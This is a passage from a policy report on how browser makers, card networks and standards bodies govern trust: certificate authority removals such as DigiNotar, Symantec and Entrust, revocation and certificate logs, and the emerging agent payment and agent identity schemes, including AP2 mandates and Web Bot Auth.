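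Browser makers gained this leverage as encryption spread. In 2017, half of the most popular sites still loaded without encryption by default, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They credit the shift to encryption partly to Let's Encrypt, which made certificates cheaper and easier to get, and partly to browser warnings about unencrypted sites. Today a site without a valid certificate would lose most of its visitors.

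### DigiNotar hid a break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs how an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. The company discovered the problem on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but it didn't tell the browser makers.

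When DigiNotar revoked its fraudulent certificates, it missed one that covered Google's sites. Attackers used it to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The attack was discovered on 28 August, after a Gmail user posted on a support forum about a warning from Chrome, which runs extra checks on Google's own certificates.

Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list within days. In Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), Johnathan Nightingale gives three reasons: DigiNotar had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how many fraudulent certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Not knowing the number ruled out a narrower response. Hoogstraaten and colleagues later identified 531 fraudulent certificates, but there may have been more, because the intruder had controlled all eight servers that issued certificates and had tampered with their records.

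The Dutch government influenced the browser makers. Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates because Dutch officials said the intruder hadn't compromised them. The Register (2011) reports that Google and possibly Microsoft did the same. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew that assurance, and Mozilla ended the exemption. On 3 September the government publicly renounced DigiNotar, and most browser makers that hadn't yet acted then did so. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for about a week at the government's request.

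The formal regulator, OPTA, had much less effect. It had registered DigiNotar as an issuer of legally binding signatures and ended that registration on 14 September, about two weeks after Mozilla's decision. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt six days later.

### Symantec and Entrust broke the rules

Symantec was too large to remove in a week, because in 2015 it had issued more than 30% of the web's valid certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) traces the case to a post about a series of questionable certificates on a public Mozilla discussion list on 19 January 2017. Google found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about their security problems.

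Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates, according to CircleID's *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (2017). Symantec strongly objected and put the number at 127. No court or regulator settled the dispute, but Google's view prevailed because Google controlled Chrome.

The companies and outside experts spent months negotiating a timetable, and Symantec sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert. Chrome rejected Symantec's oldest certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October. Even with this much notice, more than 1% of the million most popular sites still had Symantec certificates that October, so Mozilla postponed the last step in Firefox.

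Entrust's offence was less dramatic. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. In March 2024, for example, Entrust found it had issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required field. Under the forum's rules, it had five days to revoke them, but it took much longer. The missing field posed little danger, but an authority that wouldn't meet a deadline for a minor error might also miss one after a break-in.

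| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | Browser makers, within days of the news | Google | Google |
| Time from public warning to cut-off | About a week for most browsers | 21 months | Under five months, and only for new certificates |
| Sites affected | Few, mostly Dutch | More than 30% of valid certificates in 2015 | Far fewer than Symantec's; Google gave no figure |

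Google let Entrust's existing certificates run until they expired. Chrome would reject only those issued after 11 November 2024, a cut-off Google had postponed from 31 October. Apple and Mozilla announced similar cut-offs for November. Site owners therefore had time to buy a certificate elsewhere, and visitors saw few warnings. Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another certificate authority, in early 2025.

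No American agency licenses web certificate authorities, so neither Symantec nor Entrust had a home regulator that could have removed it.

### Judge, jury and executioner

One reader of Mozilla's announcement complained that Mozilla had acted as "judge, jury and executioner" over DigiNotar and harmed many innocent customers. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that DigiNotar had no right to a place on Mozilla's list, and that people who disagreed could use another browser.

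That is a weak defence, because an authority can't stay in business if even one major browser rejects its certificates. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it is judging its competitors. A better defence is that the browser makers did much of their work in public. Outsiders could read the incident reports, question Symantec and Entrust directly, and argue about the penalty before it took effect, whereas Cloudflare offers no such process when it rejects an operator.

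Readers also asked why Mozilla had kept Comodo, a larger authority that had suffered a break-in that March. Mozilla replied that Comodo had reported the attack at once and contained it. That is a sound reason, since removing authorities that admit mistakes would encourage others to hide theirs. But Symantec's 21 months suggest that larger authorities do get more time. Google could hardly have broken nearly a third of the secure web overnight, and a dominant issuer of agent credentials would have the same protection.

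### Europe tries to limit the browsers' power

The European Union tackled the browser makers' power in its revised eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity. Article 45 requires browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which name the company or person behind a site, and to show users that identity. National supervisors in the EU, rather than browser makers, approve the organisations that issue QWACs.

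Security researchers feared that this would force browsers to let the same issuers vouch for encryption keys. A government could then pressure an issuer to sign a false certificate for a webmail service and read people's messages, as the attackers did in Iran, and browsers couldn't remove the issuer. More than 300 experts signed a letter asking legislators to make clear that Article 45 "will not interfere with trust decisions" about keys and certificates, according to The Record. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) says browsers' existing requirements for issuers were in some respects stricter than the EU's.

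EFF also objected that QWACs revive an outdated idea. Chrome and Firefox used to show a verified company name beside the web address, but moved it out of the address bar in 2019 after research found that users rarely noticed when it was missing.

Supporters saw a public benefit in letting people check who runs a site. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) reports that some supporters dismissed the critics' arguments as disinformation.

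The final text, adopted in 2024, gave the critics much of what they wanted. Its preamble states that the duty to recognise QWACs doesn't affect browsers' freedom to choose how they authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. In a statement attached to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), the European Commission agrees that browsers are required to support QWACs only for displaying the site owner's identity.

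Feisty Duck's *QWAC Technical Details Emerge* describes two ways a website can use a QWAC. The QWAC can double as the site's ordinary certificate, in which case its issuer must also meet the browsers' rules. Or the site can link two certificates, an ordinary one for encryption and a QWAC for identity. Either way, browser makers still decide whose certificates can secure a connection.

Article 45a limits browser makers' control over the identity label. They may take precautions against particular QWACs only if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity, and they must notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the issuer and the certificate's holder in writing. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status intact, it must ask the browser maker to end the precautions.

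DigiNotar would easily have met that test, but Entrust might not have, because its failures were mostly missed deadlines and broken commitments. A browser could refuse such an issuer's certificates for encryption but might still have to display the issuer's statements about who owns a site.

The arrangement remains largely untested. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) sets the technical standards for QWACs, but they apply only from 6 January 2027.

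The FCC orders phone carriers to refuse traffic from a company it has removed, whereas the EU's Article 45 orders browsers to accept an issuer that a supervisor has approved. An order to accept is riskier because, if the supervisor is slow or mistaken, the browser maker has less freedom to protect its users. A law on agent credentials could instead require platforms to explain a removal and let an outside body review it, with the removal staying in force during the review.

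### Why revoking one certificate rarely worked

Removing an authority is a last resort. If someone steals a hotel's private key, the authority is supposed to revoke that one certificate, and browsers are supposed to detect the revocation.

Browsers could originally check for cancelled certificates by downloading a certificate revocation list, a signed list of their serial numbers. The lists grew long, and a browser might have to fetch a large file just to check one site. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser instead asks the certificate authority about one certificate and gets a signed answer.

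OCSP queries often failed, because the authority's server was down or because a hotel's or airport's Wi-Fi blocked them until the user logged in. Browser makers didn't want these failures to keep people from reaching websites, so most browsers loaded the site anyway when they got no answer, a policy called soft-fail. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared the check to a seat belt that snaps when you crash, because an attacker who can intercept a person's traffic can usually block the query too.

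The queries also told the authority which sites people were visiting. Hoogstraaten and colleagues used DigiNotar's OCSP log to count 298,140 internet addresses that had checked the fraudulent Google certificate, and traced 95% of them to Iran. The log helped the investigators, but other authorities were collecting the same kind of data about ordinary browsing.

DigiNotar's answers about whether a certificate was valid were also flawed, because its server flagged only certificates the company had revoked. It missed those the intruder had issued without DigiNotar's knowledge. On 1 September, on the investigators' advice, DigiNotar switched to approving only certificates on a list of known good ones, which in effect revoked the rest.

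Revocation worked poorly in practice. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could expose a server's private key. Liang Zhang and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), found that three weeks after the disclosure, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked.

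In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015), Yabing Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that many failed to check whether certificates were revoked. Mobile browsers never checked. Chrome relied on a list that Google compiled and sent to users, which covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

Revocation checking has improved since then. In 2025 Firefox began downloading a compressed record of nearly all revocations, so it can check a certificate without contacting the authority. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, shut down its OCSP service the same year, partly to protect users' privacy.

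### Shorter lifetimes instead of better revocation

If browsers can't reliably learn that a certificate is bad, the next best thing is for it to expire soon. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum approved Apple's proposal to reduce the maximum certificate lifetime in stages. No member voted against it, although five certificate authorities abstained.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
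| 1 September 2020 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

If a thief steals a key halfway through a certificate's life and nobody enforces the revocation, a 398-day certificate leaves the thief 199 days to use the key. A 47-day certificate leaves about 24. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days, which would leave about three.

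Short lifetimes also force authorities to check more often that a site still controls its domain. From 2029, an authority may rely on each check for only ten days. If a site's owner sold the domain, the seller's certificate would soon expire, even if the new owner never asked anyone to revoke it.

The drawback of short-lived certificates is that sites depend more on the authority that issues them. Few owners will renew certificates by hand every month or so, so most need software that renews them automatically. A week-long outage at the authority would barely affect a site with a yearly certificate, but could take down a site that relies on six-day ones. The authority can also cut a site off by declining to renew its certificate, without publishing a revocation that others could examine.

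### Logs that let outsiders catch a false certificate

Revocation helps only after someone has noticed a problem. Google was lucky in 2011 that its own browser detected a false certificate for its site, because most companies don't make a browser that could do this for them.

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed after the DigiNotar attack, lets every site owner look for false certificates. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a preliminary version to public logs, which use the same kind of hash tree as the log in the Agent Name Service. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry, normally within 24 hours. Chrome has rejected new certificates without these timestamps since 2018, and Safari and Firefox now do the same. An authority therefore can't issue a certificate that works in these browsers without leaving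 public evidence.

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. A Symantec brand had issued it as a test. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. A researcher, Andrew Ayer, also searched the logs and found the questionable certificates that led to Symantec's removal.

Log timestamps also made Entrust's gentler removal possible. An authority writes the issue date into each certificate, so a dishonest one could backdate new certificates to get around a cut-off. Google therefore based Entrust's cut-off on the logs' signed timestamps.

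But a log can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and it helps only if somebody checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public Cloudflare service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025, even though it has far more staff for this work than a guesthouse does. Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't trust Fina, but Microsoft did, which exposed some Windows users.

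A log also can't show whether a site is honest, since a fraudster can get a valid certificate for a look-alike domain. Browser makers handle such sites separately, with lists of dangerous pages that they update throughout the day.

### What carries over to agents

The browser makers' lists work because they cover issuers, of which there are perhaps a hundred. A small team can read the issuers' incident reports and question them in public, but nobody could do that for every agent operator. The web's experience therefore supports using a public process to admit and remove issuers of agent credentials, and faster, more limited measures for individual agents.

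Gradual removal would also work for agent identity, but only if agent operators can switch issuers easily. Entrust's customers could buy an equivalent certificate from a competitor and keep their domain. If agent operators can't switch as easily, whoever has to remove a bad issuer will hesitate.

Agent standards could copy the web's certificate logs almost unchanged to record which operator holds which key. A travel company could then watch for false credentials issued in its name. Logging every delegated token would be far less sensible because it could reveal which services people use, whereas the web's logs record that a hotel has a certificate but not who visits its site.

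Soft-fail is the easiest mistake for agent standards to avoid. A browser has to load pages quickly for impatient users, but a hotel that can't check an agent's status could let it look up prices and make it wait before it books. The hotel may then lose the booking to a competitor that doesn't make agents wait.

The biggest difference between web certificates and agent credentials is what they have to prove. A web certificate mainly has to show that a browser has reached the right domain, which an authority can check with a simple test. No issuer can test in advance whether an agent will follow its user's instructions. When an agent overspends, as in the Lisbon booking, withdrawing trust from its issuer would be the wrong remedy, because the issuer did nothing wrong.

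## Does liability restrain private gatekeepers? Evidence from card payments

Card payments give a traveller whose agent booked a €210 room a way to get the money back, which removing a careless certificate issuer does not. Networks such as Visa and Mastercard also decide who may use their systems, and they now want to decide which agents may pay. The argument for letting them is that whoever bears the loss from a bad payment should choose whom to trust, and that binding dispute rules protect people better than a technical standard alone.

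### Who pays when a purchase goes wrong

A typical card payment involves two banks. The issuer gives the shopper a card, and the acquirer handles payments for the shop. The card network carries messages between them and writes the rules that both must follow.

When a shopper disputes a charge, the issuer can take the money back from the acquirer, which then takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this chargeback with evidence such as a delivery record, and if the banks still disagree, the network decides. The shopper doesn't have to sue anyone or find out who committed any fraud.

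US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and the networks' own rules usually reduce that to zero. Banks and shops bear the rest, so they have a strong reason to detect fraud. An issuer that had to refund an AI agent's careless purchases would likewise have a strong reason to insist on better agents.

However, the $50 limit applies only when someone uses the card without authority. A user who gives an agent a card and a budget has given it some authority, so a mistaken purchase may not count as unauthorized. To show that it was, the user would need a record of what the agent was allowed to do.

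### How Visa and Mastercard approve agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops recognise agents that Visa has approved. The agent signs its requests to the shop, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. It also sends information about its purpose, any account the user has with the shop and, optionally, how it will pay. The shop or a company that handles traffic to its site checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

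The signatures follow Web Bot Auth, so any operator can produce one, but only Visa can add an agent to its registry.

Mastercard's Agent Pay gives the agent an "agentic token" to use instead of the card number. The company's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* says the tokens allow controls on individual transactions. Legal Context Protocol, an outside project that summarises such schemes, reports that agents must also register with Agent Pay.

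Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, adds a record of what the user authorised. According to Legal Context Protocol, the card issuer signs a credential that links the user to a card and lasts about a year. The user then signs the limits for the agent. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes this record as proof that consumers, shops and issuers can all rely on, and announces plans to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay.

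### Buying shoes with a $200 limit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out the checks in the most detail. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It relies on "mandates", signed instructions that ordinary code can check.

AP2's documentation includes sample data for an agent that buys a pair of gold trainers from a particular shop while the user is away, with a limit of $200:

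1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. One names the shoes and the shop, and the other allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
2. The user reads the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model controls, and approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen has them signed.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout document with a price of $199.
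4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase. Both contain a hash of the shop's document, which links them.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The wallet checks $199 against the limit and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks the item, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
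7. The shop and the processor each sign a receipt.

If the shop raised the price to $210, the wallet would have to refuse to issue a token, however the agent interpreted its instructions. The shop doesn't need to see the $200 limit, so it can't raise the price to match, though a shop that processes its own payments might see it.

The Lisbon booking would be harder because AP2 has standard conditions for items, sellers, amounts and dates, but none for free cancellation. The traveller's mandate could instead list only the codes of refundable rooms. Someone could also define a new condition, but a hotel that didn't recognise it would have to treat it as unmet. AP2 also doesn't yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, which the Lisbon booking involves.

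### What each party can prove afterwards

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lists who may be able to supply evidence in a dispute. Applied to the shoes, the list looks like this:

| Party | Records it may hold | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Checkout mandate and receipt | The agent had permission to buy these shoes here |
| Wallet, card network or payment processor | Payment mandate and receipt | The agent had permission to pay this shop $199 |
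| Shopping agent | All four | The whole purchase |

Anyone with both sets of records can match them by their hashes. AP2 does not require anyone to keep the records for a set time or hand them over.

The list does not include the user, so someone whose agent overspent might have to ask the agent's operator for the evidence, even if the operator was at fault.

The evidence also depends on who signed the open mandates. The user can sign with a credential from an issuer that the shop and wallet trust, or the company that provides the agent can sign after showing the user the terms. In the second case, the mandate proves only that the company says the user agreed. AP2's shoe example uses an agent provider's key.

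In an earlier version of AP2, which Google has since replaced, the card network or a similar body decides disputes. Under that version, losses are expected to fall on the user, the shop or the card issuer in the vast majority of cases, and on the agent only if one of its crucial decisions was wrong. Each network would set its own liability rules. An operator might therefore bear few losses from its agent's mistakes, unless the network's rules or a contract made it pay.

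### Who can cancel the purchase, and how fast

The core AP2 specification has no command for a user to withdraw an open mandate, but it recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. The wider documentation advises agent providers to let users manage active mandates, so a user's ability to cancel depends largely on the provider's app.

A wallet, network or payment processor may invalidate a payment token it has already issued. The card issuer has broader power because it can decline the next charge, normally within seconds of the network's request for approval. The user can call the bank to block the card, even if the agent's operator doesn't answer. Once a charge has gone through, the user needs a refund or a chargeback to recover the money.

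Visa can also remove an agent from its registry, but a shop that doesn't check the registry may still accept an ordinary card payment from the agent.

### Who maintains the schemes

Google transferred ownership of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the group behind passkeys, in April 2026. Google also released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is away. The FIDO Alliance also took in Verifiable Intent and assigned the payments work to a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A second group, which works on how agents authenticate, has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

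| Scheme | Who maintains it | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa announced live agent purchases in July 2026 |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | The first agent card payment in the Netherlands |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with further development at FIDO | An early draft, version 0.1 |
| AP2 | FIDO | Sample code with simulated payment companies |

Rijo reports the Dutch payment, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes the status of Verifiable Intent. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports the Visa announcement and says that purchases through Meta's Muse averaged more than $200. Ten million Americans downloaded Muse in 40 days. These figures suggest that many people want agents to shop for them, but they don't show which scheme, if any, those agents used.

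The networks are also working on common rules. EMVCo, the technical body that six card networks own, has asked for comments on a draft framework for agents' card payments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies in a payment see what the consumer had authorised, information they don't routinely share today. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes a similar effort with Ant International, a large payments company. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises shops not to wait for a single standard to win, because that probably won't happen.

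### Secure Electronic Transaction asked too much of shoppers

Visa and Mastercard announced a system close to AP2, Secure Electronic Transaction (SET), in 1996 and published version 1.0 the next year. The shopper's software hashed the order and the payment details separately, joined the two hashes and signed the result. The shop could read the order but didn't need the card number, and the bank could read the payment details but not the order. Both could check that the order and the payment details belonged together.

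SET lost to SSL, a much simpler method that browsers already supported. SSL encrypted the card number on its way to the shop but let the shop see it. With SSL, shoppers could buy by typing in a card number. SET required them to install a digital wallet and obtain a certificate, even though the law already limited their losses.

Shops had more to gain because they usually bore the loss when someone denied making an online purchase. But they had to pay for new software, and the signatures would help only after many shoppers had certificates. Few shoppers would get certificates until many shops accepted them.

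The networks moved on to 3-D Secure, which Visa launched in 2001. It lets the issuer ask the shopper to confirm an online purchase. To encourage shops to use it, the networks generally make the issuer bear the fraud losses on payments it has authenticated. Some shops still avoided it because shoppers abandoned purchases at the extra step.

Agents avoid part of SET's problem because software can manage the keys and mandates for the user. Card networks have also tried to reduce the work for shops. VentureBeat reports that Visa designed its protocol to need few changes to shops' systems, and Legal Context Protocol describes a Mastercard code that fits into the usual card fields. Judging by SET, reducing work for users and shops may matter more to a standard's success than the quality of its evidence.

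### Chip cards and the liability shift

The networks had more success with chip cards in the United States. A magnetic stripe contains fixed data that a criminal can copy onto a blank card. A chip holds a secret key and produces a new code for each payment, so stolen codes are little use for counterfeiting cards.

Before October 2015, the card issuer generally bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a US shop. From then on, if the customer's card had a chip but the shop couldn't read it, the shop's side bore the loss. No US law required shops to buy chip readers. Visa counted 392,000 locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in March 2019.

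Visa reported that losses from counterfeit cards at shops with chip readers fell by 87% over that period. But thieves could still use stolen card numbers online, where the shop has no chip to read. Federal Reserve figures show the change in the first full year:

| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
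| Both | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |

Online shopping was also growing, so chips did not cause all of the increase in remote fraud. Still, a network that makes shops liable for accepting unapproved agents should expect some fraudsters to move to payments the rule doesn't cover.

The shift also imposed the cost of counterfeit fraud on some shops that had bought chip readers in time but were waiting for the payment industry to certify the readers. Several sued, accusing the networks of conspiring to shift the losses, and Visa and Mastercard agreed in 2025 to pay nearly $200 million to settle. The networks gave fuel retailers more time because pumps were expensive to replace, postponing their deadline from October 2017 to October 2020 and then to April 2021.

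This weakens the networks' claim that whoever bears the loss should decide. Issuers, acquirers and shops bear most fraud losses, while the networks write the rules that divide those losses. A network loses business if fraud drives people away from its cards, but it doesn't refund each bad purchase itself. The chip shift worked because the networks could make others pay for carelessness, and they could do the same to agent operators that joined their schemes.

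### WikiLeaks and the Icelandic ruling

Liability gives a payment company a reason to exclude fraudsters, but not necessarily to serve lawful but unpopular customers. In December 2010, soon after WikiLeaks began publishing US diplomatic cables, PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and others stopped handling donations to it. WikiLeaks said this cut off 95% of its revenue.

No court had found that WikiLeaks broke the law by publishing the cables, and the dispute did not involve stolen cards or refunds. Teller, a payment company that Visa Europe asked to investigate, found no sign that the group's fundraising company had broken Visa's rules or Icelandic law. Visa Europe kept the block in place anyway while it continued its own inquiry.

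DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected the donations, bypassed the block in July 2011 through Valitor, Visa's partner in Iceland. Valitor closed the service within a day. DataCell sued, and in July 2012 a Reykjavik court ruled that Valitor had broken its contract. The court ordered Valitor to reopen the service or pay 800,000 krónur a day (about $6,000 at the time). Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in April 2013.

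The first ruling came 19 months after the block began, and it bound only Valitor. DataCell had also complained to the European Commission, which took the preliminary view in 2012 that the card companies had probably not broken EU competition law. In 2019, an Icelandic court ordered Valitor to pay about 1.2 billion krónur in damages. The cost fell on the local company, which had a contract, while Visa and Mastercard had no contract with WikiLeaks that a court could enforce.

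An agent operator could face the same difficulty. If a network removed it from a registry and shops then refused its agents, the operator might have no contract with those shops and only limited rights against the network.

### Games removed under payment pressure

In July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout asked payment companies to stop serving game stores that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. Days later, Valve, which runs the game store Steam, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and then removed many adult games. The smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including many the campaign had not targeted, so it could keep taking payments while it reviewed them. It began restoring free games about a week later.

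Mastercard said it had not reviewed any game or required restrictions on these stores, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had dealt with the processors and their banks, which had refused to accept Valve's existing policy. According to Valve, the processors cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that are illegal or could harm Mastercard's brand.

Each company could therefore say another was responsible. A developer whose lawful game disappeared had no contract with Mastercard, and Mastercard had made no decision that the developer could appeal. The pressure also came from fear for a brand's reputation, which no chargeback rule could have resolved.

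Legal liability can lead card networks to exclude more lawful customers. In 2022, a US judge allowed a lawsuit to proceed against Visa over its role in processing payments for the owner of Pornhub. A network that might have to pay damages for keeping a customer, but loses only small fees by dropping one, will tend to drop customers it has doubts about. Victims of abuse may well need the right to sue, but that right doesn't protect lawful customers from exclusion.

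A business that loses its account with one bank can also be rejected by others. Mastercard keeps a list called MATCH, and acquirers must add certain merchants to it when they close those merchants' accounts. Other acquirers check the list before they accept a new merchant, and an entry normally lasts five years. A similar list of agent operators would stop a fraudster from moving to another bank, but it would also spread one bank's mistake to the rest.

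### A public register for open banking

In European open banking, banks control access to accounts, but national authorities decide which companies may connect. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, a customer can let another company read a bank account or start a payment from it. National authorities license or register these companies and publish lists of them, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) combines in a central register.

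A bank generally can't refuse a company on the register because it dislikes the company's business, and it can't require a contract before giving it access. It may block access at once for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised use, but it must immediately tell the national authority, which then reviews the decision.

The rules also require a bank to refund a payment that a customer reports as unauthorised, normally by the end of the next business day. This applies even if another company started the payment and the two have not yet settled who was at fault. That company must hold insurance or a similar guarantee, and it must compensate the bank if it was at fault.

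Banks have still found ways to obstruct competitors. Some added login steps or built unreliable connections, and in 2020 the EBA told national authorities to have such obstacles removed. When a regulator withdraws a company's licence, the certificate that identifies the company to banks may also stay valid until its issuer cancels it, so a careful bank checks the register as well.

AP2 could already make some use of this system. A user's payment mandate can list which payment companies may start a transfer, and AP2 identifies each one by its name and the web domain on its EU certificate. But the bank learns from this only which payment company it is dealing with. The agent that chose the hotel may belong to someone else who has no licence.

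A comparable law for agents could let card networks suspend an operator for suspected fraud but require them to justify the suspension to a regulator. It could also stop the networks from excluding licensed operators to protect their own brands. The drawback is that someone would have to license the operators. A student who built their own travel-booking agent would probably have to work through a licensed company, which could turn the student away.

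## How one agent-identity standard could come to dominate

Companies are choosing agent-identity standards mainly by deploying them, and the standards bodies are following. Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing an agent's web requests, ran in production for 14 months before an IETF working group adopted a draft of it. Official work on agent identity has moved more slowly, and much of it does not address which agents a website should trust.

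### Web Bot Auth was in use before it had a working group

Rijo and the IETF's own records give the order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cloudflare publishes the proposal and files the first draft |
| 15 June 2025 | The IETF creates a provisional group |
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare begins accepting signatures from Verified bots |
| October 2025 | Visa and Mastercard build their agent-payment schemes on the protocol |
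| 23 October 2025 | The IETF approves the working group's charter |
| 4 May 2026 | Google publishes advice on checking its agent's signatures |
| 1 September 2026 | The working group adopts the draft |

Cloudflare had a commercial reason to hurry. On the day it began accepting signatures, it also opened a trial that let sites charge crawlers for pages, and a site can't bill a crawler without knowing who owns it.

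The working group planned to send finished specifications for approval by April 2026, according to its IETF charter, but it had not adopted a first draft by then. It can still change the protocol, though changes are now harder because ChatGPT agent already signs its requests and Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support. The draft it has since adopted, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), includes test data for a "legacy" form of one header field, presumably because some software still sends it. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

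### The slower official work

A newer IETF group, DAWN, is working on how software finds agents. Its charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), has IETF approval and was last updated on 22 October. Under a DAWN standard, a guest's phone could list the agents available in a hotel lobby, or a travel agent could look up the agents that a partner company publishes. The standard would not show whether those agents can be trusted, because the charter excludes methods of judging trust. It also excludes identity management and searches across the wider internet, although a later charter could add any of these.

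Eric Rescorla, who co-wrote Anonymous Bot Authentication, objected to this narrow scope at a July meeting in Vienna. He complained that the group would solve "the problem that is really easy" and had no plan for anything difficult (IETF, 2026, meeting notes). Charles Eckel, who voted for the charter, welcomed the limits because they leave identity and permissions to groups such as WIMSE (IETF, 2026, published comment).

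Even the easier problem has attracted many rival solutions. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes proposals from Verisign, Identity Digital and others to list agents in the domain name system. Southern (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* that a coalition including Google, Microsoft and GitHub published its own specification in June, before DAWN had a charter.

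The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is leaving most of the choice to industry. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, promises support for company-written standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

Earlier that month, NIST had published a concept paper on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project to show organisations how to apply existing standards, such as OAuth and SPIFFE, to their own agents. At first the project would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would not help the hotel in Lisbon.

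The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference listing that still described the project as "planned" in November. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback continuously (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

NIST's *Back to the Future*, which draws on those comments, helps explain the narrow start. An employer can use existing standards to give its own agents separate credentials. But a shop has little control over a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password with it, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

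The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, have also begun developing standards for agents. Governments are members of the ITU but have no formal role at the IETF, so a government that wanted other countries to adopt a mandatory agent register would probably do better to propose it at the ITU.

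### Who can change the Model Context Protocol

Companies adopted MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, without waiting for any of these bodies. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic had set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI, Google and others. MCP does much more than identify agents, but it specifies how an agent registers with a tool and gets permission to use it. Whoever can change MCP therefore influences what the tool's owner can learn about the agent.

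In October 2026, Bucknall and colleagues compared how the foundation and MCP are run with how the IETF is run.

| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the leaders | A committee of ten randomly drawn participants fills many senior posts | Eight companies appoint all but one member of the foundation's board; MCP's maintainers join by invitation |
| How long they serve | Mostly two-year terms | MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life |
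| Who can remove them | Twenty eligible participants can start a recall | The wider community has no way to do so |

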